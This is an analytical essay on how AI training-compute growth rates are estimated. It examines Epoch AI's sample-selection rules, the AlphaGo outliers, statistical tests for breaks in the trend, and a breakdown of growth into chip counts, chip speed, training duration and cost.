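If we count only systems that used at least 100 units, one qualifies in year 1, two in year 2 and all three from year 3. The smaller systems enter just above the floor and lower the fitted rate to 6.3x. Over the first three years alone, the rate would be 3.2x. Epoch AI's database uses this kind of floor, set at 10^23 FLOP, and confusingly also calls the models above it "large-scale". GPT-3 was the largest model in the world when it passed that floor in 2020. By November 2023, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B, a small language model, had passed it too. A fixed floor is useful for counting how many models have exceeded a given amount of compute, but the slope of the models above it understates growth.

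Citations cause the opposite problem. A new paper hasn't had time to collect thousands of citations, so a strict citation rule would leave the most recent years nearly empty. Sevilla and colleagues therefore chose systems from 2020 onwards by their own judgement. People tend to notice big new models at once and small ones only later. If the small and medium systems of year 5 are missing because people haven't noticed them yet, the fitted rate in the invented dataset rises to 12.9x.

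The current rule for notable models has a similar weakness. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the criteria for its database, a model can now qualify through 5,000 citations, a million monthly users or a state-of-the-art result. It can also qualify if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If Grok 4 cost about $500 million, that threshold is now about $5 million. The cost criterion brings in important commercial models that have no academic paper, but it also makes high compute a reason for inclusion. Hardly any system from the early 2010s meets this criterion, because training runs were cheap then. Another Epoch AI page still gives the citation requirement as 1,000, so researchers using the data should record which version of the rule applied.

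Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate for notable models has risen since May 2024. Its newer fit covers 428 models released up to September 2025, compared with 333 in the earlier fit, and gives 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The headline above the chart says 4.4x. New releases, revised estimates and the change of rule could all have contributed, and we can't separate their effects from the model counts alone.

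Sevilla and colleagues recognised that their criteria favoured large and recent systems, but they expected this to lengthen the doubling time, presumably because the large-scale group had grown more slowly than the rest. That holds if a rule adds large systems throughout the period, but adding them mainly at the recent end makes the line steeper. They were also concerned about little-cited papers, which are easier to find from recent years than from decades ago. A bigger dataset would therefore gain mostly small recent systems, which would flatten the line.

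Undisclosed models also flatten the trend. If the developers of the large systems in years 4 and 5 publish nothing, a fit to the remaining thirteen gives 7.2x. Following only the largest known system each year gives an even lower figure, 5.0x. The real data already have this problem. Epoch AI's list has eight notable models from July 2025 onwards, but it doesn't include GPT-5, and only Grok 4 has more compute than GPT-4 had in 2023. Most of the other seven have trained parameters that anyone can download, and developers who release these usually describe the training in enough detail for a compute estimate.

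One remedy is to estimate the missing models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its study of China, and the trend hardly changed. But that was in January 2025, before so many recent models were missing from the data.

The notability rule can also distort comparisons between groups. Epoch AI dropped it for the China study because Chinese models had been less likely to meet the criteria. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the 3,731 models in its wider database as notable.

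### Language models catching up

Language models have the fastest growth rates in the May 2024 results, mostly because they started with less compute than other systems. In the invented dataset, suppose the largest system in year 1 uses 100 units of compute, and a new branch of research starts that year with a system that uses 1 unit. If the branch matches the largest system by year 5, its compute has grown from 1 to 1,000,000 in four years, or 32x a year, although nothing else in the field has grown faster than 10x a year. Once it has caught up, the branch can't keep growing at 32x a year unless the frontier speeds up.

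Epoch AI found this pattern in the ten largest language models. A single trend line fitted from June 2017 gives growth of 10.0x a year. If the line is allowed to bend, it does so around June 2020 (90% interval: April 2019 to December 2021), and growth afterwards is 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). GPT-3 came out just before the bend and was the largest model of any kind at the time. Epoch AI adds that the data are also consistent with growth of up to 7x a year after 2020, so the slowdown is clearer than the exact rate since.

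The starting date contributes to the high figure. Epoch AI starts in June 2017 because that is when the transformer appeared, and because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier notable language models. This leaves out GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016. Epoch AI's current list estimates that GNMT used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times as much as the original transformer, so language systems had been near the frontier before the transformer. The line starts low because the transformer was a research project that used little compute and the first models built on it were small.

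The order in which a researcher applies two selection rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. Selecting language models first and then the ten largest of them includes the small models of 2017 to 2019. For its China study, Epoch AI instead took the ten largest models of any kind at each date and then kept only the language models, specifically to exclude those still catching up. It found that training compute for models from outside China had grown 4.8x a year since 2018, with no bend in the preferred fit. The two studies also differ in coverage and end date, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between 4.8x and 10.0x.

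Epoch AI's current headline rate of 5x a year is measured from 2020, so it excludes most of the catch-up. The rate covers the five largest language models, according to its dashboard.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two of DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have complicated compute trends more than any other systems. In the dataset behind the 2022 paper, AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master.

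The effect of these two points depends on where they fall in the series. In 2018 they were near the end and made growth look steeper. As later systems extended the series, they fell closer to the beginning and made growth look slower. For the systems Sevilla and colleagues classed as large-scale, training compute doubled every 3.0 months between late 2015 and the end of 2017, but every 10.7 months over 2016–2022.

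Epoch AI measured how including the two AlphaGo systems affects the growth rate of its running top ten. A single line fitted from 2010 to May 2024 gives almost the same rate either way, 5.26x a year with them and 5.30x without them. They fall near the middle of the period, where a high point raises the whole line but barely changes its slope. If the fit allows for a change of pace around 2018, the recent rate is 3.3x a year with the AlphaGo systems (2.8x to 4.1x) and 4.2x without them (3.6x to 4.9x). Over six years, the faster rate leads to about four times as much compute.

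Epoch AI leaves out systems that learned a game through reinforcement learning and spent most of their compute on self-play, calling them "non-central examples of modern machine learning". Game-playing systems also follow no clear trend. Sevilla and colleagues found a 95% interval for their growth of 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is consistent with no growth.

But there are good reasons to keep them. DeepMind did carry out these training runs, and they show how much a developer was willing to pay in 2017. Rough outside estimates quoted by Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Removing points because they lie far from a line also makes the line look more reliable than it is. Epoch AI made this exception only for these two systems, and not for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned the video games StarCraft II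 and Dota 2 largely by playing against themselves. The objection to reinforcement learning has also weakened, because developers of language models now use a growing share of their compute for it.

An outlier distorts the sample most under rules that compare each system with the record. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so under Lohn's rule a later system needs at least a tenth of that, 1.6 × 10^22, to count. The first in Epoch AI's list to reach that threshold is Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019, almost two years later. Without the AlphaGo systems, GNMT would hold the record and the threshold would be 6.6 × 10^20, low enough to include GPT-2 and several other systems from those two years. A top-ten rule is less affected because AlphaGo Zero takes only one of the ten places.

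The trend for record-setting systems is even more sensitive to which systems are counted, but the 2022 paper gives different doubling times in its text and its table. In the text, Sevilla and colleagues say that record compute after 2015 doubled once a year with the two AlphaGo systems included. The table gives 8.5 months for the same case and 7.5 months without them. The table's row labels are correct, even though the row that excludes two systems contains nine and the other only seven. Without AlphaGo Zero, several later systems that used less compute than it did become record-setters, and the nine bring the total to the 26 in the paper's chart, which also leaves out the AlphaGo systems. The 95% interval printed for the 7.5-month figure must contain an error, since its upper end, 7.1 months, is below the median of 7.6. Growth is faster without the two systems in both the text and the table,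 but neither is a reliable source for how much faster.

The compute estimates for both systems have since changed so much that the old argument may no longer apply. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. The AlphaGo Zero figure is about 240 times lower than OpenAI's and would place the system fifth among the notable models released by October 2017, with a tenth of GNMT's compute.

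This is probably because the new figures count only the updates to the network, not the games it played against itself. DeepMind trained the larger AlphaGo Zero on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions, and a forward pass through that network takes about 33 billion operations. Multiplying these numbers, then tripling the result to include the backward pass, gives 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, almost exactly the new figure. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are still listed at 1.1 × 10^23 and 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so if this explanation is right, the list mixes two ways of counting.

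With the new figures, the AlphaGo systems are no longer outliers. GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's comparison of the two no longer shows a stall. But growth in the largest runs still looks slower after 2016. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT and every 7.9 months from GNMT to GPT-3.

### Thin data in the early years

A top-ten rule may have another weakness. The tests with different cut-offs can't rule it out because they all use the same early data. This argument is an inference from how the rule works, and no published measurement supports it.

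If a database holds only a fraction of the systems from its early years, a trend line through the top ten will be too steep. The tenth-largest of 20 systems is a middling one, while the tenth-largest of 200 is in the top 5%. Some middling systems will therefore get into the early top ten, making the early points too low. Later, when coverage is better, only very large systems will get in.

Epoch AI's coverage has improved over time. It describes its coverage as quite sparse before 2010, fair for language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, and most thorough since. In June 2026 the database held 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 2,337 from later years. Much of that increase is real, because developers trained far more models. Real growth in the number of models doesn't bias a selection of the ten largest, which is biased only when systems are missing from the database.

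Two results fit this suspicion. First, the Z threshold gives growth of 3.7x a year, while the top ten gives 5.3x. The Z threshold compares each system with others of its own time, so it includes a roughly constant share of them. Second, the top ten outpaced notable models only in the early years. Its rate after 2018 is 4.2x a year, nearly the same as the 4.1x for notable models over the whole period. A real burst of growth at the frontier before 2018 would also produce both results.

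Other evidence suggests that thin early data does not badly distort the ranking. If it did, growth in the top twenty should be distorted more than growth in the top five, because a top twenty reaches further down into that data. The rates are 5.43x for the top twenty and 5.32x for the top five, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest systems of any year are also usually famous, so a database is more likely to miss small ones. Thin data probably still exaggerates early growth in the top ten somewhat, but there is no good way to tell by how much, so the rate since 2018 is safer for projections.

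### Matching the rule to the question

Anyone forecasting the size of the largest training runs, for instance to set a legal threshold or plan a power supply, should use a running top five or top ten and start after 2018. For language models, 2020 is a better start, because growth before then was mostly catch-up. Extrapolating from mid-2020 at 9.5x per year instead of 5x would overestimate the largest model's training compute by a factor of 13 after four years.

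A sample of notable models is useful for answering questions about research as a whole, such as how much compute an influential project usually takes and whether a university could afford it. It doesn't represent all AI systems, most of which never become notable. Lohn points out that measuring a trend for all models would require a representative dataset, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that its database is representative.

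A fixed compute floor is the right rule for estimating how many models a law will cover, provided the researcher counts the models above it each year and doesn't fit a growth rate to their compute. Comparisons between countries work best without a notability requirement, as in the China study.

The growth rate of a single branch, such as robotics or biology, shows how quickly the branch could expand while its systems are still small. That rate shouldn't be extrapolated past the point where the branch would overtake the frontier. A single company's growth rate has a similar limit, and with only a few flagship models, the data barely establish a trend.

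A study of how much developers were willing to spend on one project should include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and count the cost of self-play. There is a fair case for dropping them from a trend meant to predict the size of language models. A careful author will report the growth rate with and without them.

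## Deciding whether the data show one trend or several

After choosing which systems to count, researchers must decide whether to fit a straight line or one that bends. A straight line gives a single growth rate for the whole period. If growth sped up or slowed down, that rate is only an average, and it may be wrong for the years that matter most to a forecast. But a line that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, even if the bend only follows random scatter, so researchers need a way to tell whether a bend reflects a real change in growth.

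### Fitting one straight line

Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so researchers fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so compute doubles every 3.61 / b months.

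The points can lie far from the line even when the slope is precise. In Epoch AI's 2024 fit to notable models, the typical model was about 1.8 orders of magnitude above or below the line, which is a factor of 60. Yet the 90% interval for the growth rate was only 3.7x to 4.6x a year. The uncertainty in a slope is roughly

typical distance from the line / (√n × standard deviation of the dates)

where n is the number of systems. Epoch AI had 333. If they were spread evenly from 2010 to May 2024, the standard deviation of their dates would be 4.2 years and the uncertainty would be 1.8 / (18.2 × 4.2) = 0.024 orders of magnitude a year. That gives a 90% interval of about 3.8x to 4.5x, close to the published one. So a narrow interval tells a reader little about how large the next model will be. It also takes for granted that a straight line is the right shape.

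Papers often report R², the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. It is 0.60 in Epoch AI's newer fit to 428 notable models. R² is a poor guide to whether a trend has a break because it depends heavily on the length of the period. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to all their milestone systems, R² was 0.70 for 2010–2022 and 0.33 for 2016–2022, although the doubling times were similar, at 5.6 and 6.7 months.

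### Allowing for a break

There are two common ways to let the line change. A kinked line has two straight segments that meet at the break point, so the growth rate changes but the level doesn't. A line with a jump has two segments that need not meet, so compute can suddenly step up or down. If t is the date and τ is the break point, the kinked line is

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

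where c is the change in slope. A line with a jump has one more term, d, which applies only after τ. Epoch AI's tables label the kinked line "discrete acceleration", even where growth slows down.

The difference between a kink and a jump matters to a forecaster because a kink means growth has settled at a new pace, whereas after a jump, growth may continue at the old pace from a different level.

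To choose between the lines, most of these researchers use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that gets lower as the fit improves and higher with each extra parameter. Leaving out a constant, it is

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

where S is the sum of the squared distances from the line and k is the number of parameters. With 100 systems, each extra parameter adds ln(100) = 4.6 points. A kinked line needs two more than a straight one, the break date and the change in slope, so it starts 9.2 points behind. It gets a lower BIC only if it reduces the squared distances by about 9%. A line with a jump needs a third extra parameter and has to reduce them by about 13%.

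If two lines seemed equally likely beforehand, a BIC difference of D corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to 1 in favor of the one with the lower BIC. A difference of 2 means odds of only 2.7 to 1, while a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1. Lohn treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong.

These odds hold only if each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. That is doubtful for the largest models, since one developer may train several of them on the same cluster. If the distances are related, 100 models contain less information than 100 independent ones would, and the odds are exaggerated.

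Epoch AI therefore uses two further checks. In ten-fold cross-validation, it fits the line to nine-tenths of the data, measures the error on the remaining tenth and repeats this for each tenth. It also bootstraps the whole procedure, searching for the best break date again in every resample. This gives an interval for the break date and shows how often a line with a break beats a straight one.

### Three readings of 2012 to 2022

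In 2018, OpenAI gave the data the simplest reading, a single fast trend since 2012 with a doubling time of 3.4 months. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov argued in 2021 that this trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had grown by about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 but by less than one between 2018 and 2021.

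Lyzhov estimated that getting back on the trend would take a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. This probably understated the gap, because extending OpenAI's trend from AlexNet to the spring of 2021 gives well over 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

The argument depended on there being no larger run, so a single mistaken estimate could have undone it. Lyzhov's readers suggested DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar as a larger run. An earlier calculation had put it at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which would have kept the record close to the trend. That calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 versions of the program for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered the whole group, in which older versions served only as fixed opponents. He recalculated the figure as 2.0 × 10^23 using details from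 DeepMind's later paper. Another reader found that Lyzhov had confused individual chips with the boards that hold them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The objection failed, and Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23.

Lyzhov's argument relies on records, which are a poor guide to a trend because they often stand for a long time and then rise sharply. Epoch AI's current list has a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero and still shows a stall, but an earlier one. For almost three years after GNMT in September 2016, no listed model used more than 1.3 times as much compute as GNMT. In May 2020, GPT-3 used 47 times as much. The record rose by only about 20% over the next 15 months, until Google's FLAN 137B used more than six times as much compute as GPT-3 in September 2021. Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's rate had failed, but the stall ended within months of the post.

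Sevilla and colleagues proposed three eras instead. The evidence for a change around 2010 is strong. The doubling time was 21.3 months before then (95% interval: 17.0 to 29.3) and 5.7 months for regular-scale systems afterwards (4.3 to 9.0), so the intervals are far apart. Starting the second era in 2012 gives nearly the same rate. The data show no jump at either date. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because by then researchers were training large models on GPUs and some deep networks were beating older methods.

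"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" dates its third era from late 2015, with AlphaGo. In its account, a few companies then started a separate trend of large-scale systems, which doubled about every ten months, while regular-scale systems continued as before. The paper gives the gap between the two groups as 10-fold to 100-fold in one place and 100-fold to 1,000-fold in another. A single number is hard to give, probably because the gap between the fitted lines shrank from about 1,300-fold in 2016 (4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^18) to about 30-fold by 2022. If both groups had kept growing at the same rates, the lines would have met around 2027.

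The paper's summary table contains a misprint. It has the line for regular-scale systems rising from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP between 2010 and 2022, which would mean a doubling time of more than 12 months. A later table gives the end point as 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the reported 5.7 months. Comparing a published doubling time with the end points of its line takes only a minute and is worth doing for any source.

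### Reconciling 3.4 months with 5.7 months

Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart, to find out why their result differed from OpenAI's. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals.

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
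| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

Over the period OpenAI studied, the larger sample's 31 systems show almost the same growth rate as OpenAI's 15. So the disagreement doesn't come from the compute estimates or the sample size.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. There may have been a single trend, which slowed from a doubling every 3.7 months to one every 4.5 months. Or the large-scale systems may have split off into a separate trend in late 2015. In that case, OpenAI's line was too steep because it ran from ordinary systems in 2012 to a mixture of ordinary and large-scale ones in 2017.

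*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* favours treating large-scale systems as a separate trend for two main reasons. First, this seems to fit Lyzhov's finding that the single trend stopped after 2017. Second, the paper suggests that a sharp change in funding explains the large-scale systems. It also notes that regular-scale systems grew at about the same rate before and after the large-scale trend began, as expected if the two groups are separate.

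They say they are "not confident" in a distinction they first drew by eye. With so few large systems, the slower growth might be noise. They also couldn't tell, without inside information, whether projects such as AlphaGo were a new kind of investment or the next step in an existing trend.

In the first two rows of the table, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half. This is possible only because the lines for the two halves don't meet. For all systems, the first line reaches 1 × 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the next starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. The gap more likely comes from a change in the mix of systems in the sample, or from each line following the noise in a short period, since the compute behind influential research surely didn't fall 20-fold in a month. So the slowdown from 3.7 to 4.5 months isn't a bend in one continuous line, and the intervals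 for the two doubling times overlap almost entirely anyway.

Dividing the data in 2016 gives better evidence for the reading the paper favors. The line for 2010–2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the line for regular-scale systems in 2016–2022 starts at the same value. The doubling times, 5.3 and 5.9 months, are also close. The training compute of influential regular-scale systems does seem to have grown steadily throughout.

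Separating out the large systems doesn't fully explain the difference from OpenAI's result, although Sevilla and colleagues say that either this or the longer period would be enough. Removing the large systems from OpenAI's period lengthens the doubling time only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes about half of the gap in growth rates. The rest is within the margin of error, but that margin is wide.

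The split also moves the slowdown into the large-scale group. The doubling time for these systems rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and here the intervals don't overlap. Much of this increase is due to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose compute estimates Epoch AI has since cut drastically. Lyzhov's stall doesn't help decide between the explanations either. It compares AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3, both in the large-scale group, so it is evidence that the largest runs slowed down, whether or not they were a separate population.

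The ten-month doubling time for large-scale models didn't last. Had that trend continued from early 2022, it would have reached about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used roughly ten times as much. By 2024 Epoch AI had replaced the large-scale category with a running top ten, and the question became whether growth at the frontier had sped up or slowed down.

### The slowdown around 2018

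In December 2023 Lohn compared a straight line with one that bends around 2017 for systems near the record. The bent line had a Bayesian Information Criterion 32 points lower, which corresponds to odds of about nine million to one in its favor. He also used the Akaike Information Criterion, which adds two points per parameter regardless of sample size, and reported a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better.

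Such odds are good evidence that one straight line doesn't fit these systems, but they don't show that growth was still slowing in 2023, since a kinked line has a constant growth rate after its break. Lohn's evidence for a continuing slowdown was more informal. He noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it wasn't yet training GPT-5. Both could also be true of a company that released models less often while its compute grew at a steady rate.

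Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 on its running top ten, with data from 2010 to May 2024. The third column of the table shows how much each line lowers the BIC compared with a straight line.

| Sample | Line | BIC reduction | Break date | Growth after the break (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without two AlphaGo systems | Kinked | 20.9 | January 2018 | 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Without two AlphaGo systems | With a jump | 19.2 | August 2018 | 4.8x a year (3.8x to 6.0x) |
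| With them | Kinked | 37.9 | January 2018 | 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| With them | With a jump | 44.2 | June 2018 | 4.4x a year (3.7x to 5.3x) |

Both kinds of break beat the straight line in essentially every bootstrap resample. The result also doesn't depend on using ten models, since a line with a jump lowered the BIC by 38 to 53 points for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty. Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising, but it did much worse than the straight line.

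The date and type of break are much less certain. When the kinked line is fitted without the AlphaGo systems, the interval for the date of the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table. The kinked line scores only 1.7 points better than the line with a jump, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale. Yet the choice between them changes the later growth rate from 4.2x to 4.8x a year, enough to double a projection after five years. The case for a lasting slowdown is also weaker if there was a jump, because the interval for growth afterwards includes 5.3x a year, the average for the whole period.

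Cross-validation supports a break much less strongly than BIC does. For frontier models without the AlphaGo systems, the mean squared error is 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kinked line and 0.54 for the line with a jump. For Google DeepMind's own models, BIC strongly supported a jump, but Epoch AI kept the straight line because the jump increased the cross-validation error. For the frontier, the kinked line's error is only 0.02 lower than the straight line's. Epoch AI prefers the kinked line but says it is not confident in this interpretation.

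Epoch AI found that training compute at the frontier has grown more slowly since around 2018 than it did in the mid-2010s. It saw no sign of a further slowdown by May 2024, so it also concluded that growth had not slowed "in recent years". For the top language models, the estimated growth rate since they caught up with the frontier in 2020 is 5.0x a year if the fitted trend has a kink and 6.7x if it has a jump.

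Later models support this view. The compute used in the largest known training run doubled every 5.8 months, or grew 4.2x a year, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. This estimate uses only two points, but it shows no sign of the continuing slowdown that Lohn described.

### Notable models as a whole

Epoch AI found no clear break in the training compute trend for notable models. A straight line had the best BIC, 6.2 points lower than a kinked line and 9.5 points lower than a line with a jump. Cross-validation errors were nearly identical, at 3.27 for the straight and kinked lines and 3.28 for the line with a jump.

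This result is uncertain too. In the bootstrap, a kinked line beat the straight one in 42% of resamples, and a line with a jump did so in 46%. The 90% interval for growth after a kink runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. The upper figure is meaningless as a growth rate because Epoch AI requires only ten models on each side of a break. In some resamples the best break therefore falls late in 2023, leaving only a few months of data to fit the line after it.

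A real change in the growth rate could easily go unnoticed in this sample, because notable models scatter widely around any trend line. If 333 models were spread evenly over the period, with a break in the middle and the same scatter as in Epoch AI's data, the growth rate would have to change by a factor of about two, for instance from 3x to 6x a year, before a kinked line had a lower BIC than a straight one. With a smaller change, the straight line would usually have the lower BIC.

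The top ten models typically lie about 0.7 orders of magnitude from the trend line, compared with 1.8 for the full sample. This smaller scatter makes a change of a given size easier to see at the frontier, even though there are fewer models.

The growth rates of the two groups may also have changed in opposite directions. Up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Including the next four years of data raised the rate for notable models to 4.1x and lowered the rate for frontier models to 5.3x. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out that growth among notable models sped up. So "no clear break" means that a straight line summarizes the data adequately, which is a weaker claim than constant growth.

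### Break tests since 2024

Epoch AI's study of Chinese models, with data to January 2025, included a more formal break test. For each group, it compared a straight line with lines with one break, with or without a jump. It rejected any line that jumped downwards, because a sudden fall is implausible for the largest models. If the BIC scores were less than two points apart, Epoch AI chose the line with the lower cross-validation error. If those errors were within 5% of each other, it chose the line with the fewest parameters.

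Epoch AI chose a trend with a kink in October 2021 for the Chinese models, with growth of 2.9x a year afterwards. For models from elsewhere, it kept a straight line from 2018. That line doesn't contradict the earlier slowdown, because a series that begins in 2018 can't show a break in that year.

These results depend on the rules for breaking ties. The table shows what happens if one simply takes the line with the lowest BIC.

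| Group | Epoch AI's choice | Lowest BIC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Kink in October 2021, then 2.9x a year | Jump in April 2021, then 3.5x a year |
| Other models | No break, 4.8x a year | Break in December 2019, then 4.3x a year |

The gap between the groups widens by about 66% a year with Epoch AI's choice, but by only 23% with the fit that has the lowest BIC. Lowering the minimum number of models in a segment from ten to five also changes the result, producing a break in late 2019 for the non-Chinese models, followed by growth of 4.4x a year. But all the non-Chinese growth rates are between 4.3x and 4.8x a year, so none of these choices suggests a large slowdown after 2020.

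Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. That interval includes the 4.2x a year it found for 2018 to May 2024, so there is no good evidence that growth has sped up. The two estimates also come from different samples.

A single growth rate for the whole period since 2020 can't show whether growth has changed during that time. Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026 and says compute has grown about 10,000-fold over the period. At the headline rate of 5x a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, so a series starting at the beginning of 2020 would end around September 2025. Both numbers are rounded, so this end date is approximate, but the headline rate may reflect little of what happened in 2026.

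Another way to look for a recent change is to measure the speed of the largest training systems. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It projects that a site in Abilene, Texas, will reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second in 2026. That is a rise of roughly 160x in four years, or 3.55x a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's range for training compute. The comparison isn't exact, because training compute also grows when developers run the chips for longer, and the 2026 figure is for a planned system.

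The newest studies in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from September to 18 November 2026, report a slowdown in AI chip sales but don't include a new test for a break in the training compute trend. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Those sales include chips for every purpose, so they don't show that compute for the largest training runs is growing more slowly.

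A new break in the trend would take a long time to detect. If growth at the frontier slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, new models would fall a further 0.3 orders of magnitude below the old line each year. With eight or nine frontier models a year, as in Epoch AI's non-Chinese sample, and the usual scatter around the line, it would take nearly three years for a kinked line to have a lower BIC than a straight one.

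The compute record has not changed since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the largest run had grown 5x a year since then, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, more than eight times Grok 4's compute. Either growth has stalled or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough detail for an estimate. The record also barely changed for 15 months after GPT-3, then rose more than fivefold within weeks.

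## Splitting the growth into spending, chips and training time

A trend line shows how fast training compute has grown but not why. To find out why, researchers go back to the formula they use to estimate one system's compute from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

When each factor grows steadily, the yearly growth rates multiply. If a developer uses 1.5x as many chips every year, each 1.4x as fast, and trains for 1.2x as long, its training compute grows by 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5x per year, as long as utilisation stays the same. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so a factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the total growth rate.

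Researchers can also split the growth by money. Training compute equals the amount spent multiplied by price-performance, the computation a developer gets per dollar, so

growth in spending ≈ growth in compute / growth in price-performance

Cottier and colleagues assume that price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38x. If training compute grows 5x a year, Epoch AI's current rate, spending should grow 5 / 1.38 = 3.6x a year, close to the 3.5x that Epoch AI reports. On these figures, about 80% of the growth comes from higher spending and 20% from cheaper computation. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

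The 1.38x figure applies to 32-bit arithmetic, but developers have since moved to faster 16-bit and, in part, 8-bit formats. Each move brought a one-off gain on top of the 1.38x, so the formula overstates spending growth in years when many developers switched.

### Chips, speed and duration since 2018

Epoch AI measured three of the four factors for frontier models released since 2018. It fitted a log-linear trend to each and repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models. The shares in the last column come from the logarithms of the growth rates.

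| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Duration | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

These rates multiply to 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. Developers don't report all three figures for every model, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to the product of the three figures, using only models that had all of them, it got 4.27x a year, which isn't significantly different from 4.17x.

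Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had too few figures for it, and those showed only a slight rise. Including it would have attributed about 7% of the growth to utilisation, with a 90% interval of 0% to 12%. In the fit to models with complete data, the other factors already account for all the growth, but that fit is too uncertain to rule out a small contribution from utilisation.

The results are similar for the top five, ten or fifteen models. In the top five, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth, so the very largest runs may depend more on bigger clusters. Chip speed is more sensitive to the starting year, growing 1.6x a year if the series begins in 2017. This rate is outside the table's interval, which allows for chance variation among the models but not for the choice of starting year.

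### What training runs cost

Using more chips and running them for longer both add to the cost of training, and together they raised the number of chip-hours per run by 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6x a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier run rose 2.4x a year from 2016, so the price of a chip-hour must have stayed roughly flat or fallen slightly while each chip became 1.41x faster a year. This comparison is approximate because the two studies cover different years.

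The 2.4x figure covers energy and the hardware value that a run uses up. At the assumed rate of progress, chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out, so a 90-day run on new hardware uses up about 8% of the hardware's price. On this basis, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, while buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million.

Cottier and colleagues also tried other ways of counting:

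| What the cost includes | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up, plus energy | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's TPUs | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x | 22 |
| Renting the chips at cloud prices | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x | 36 |
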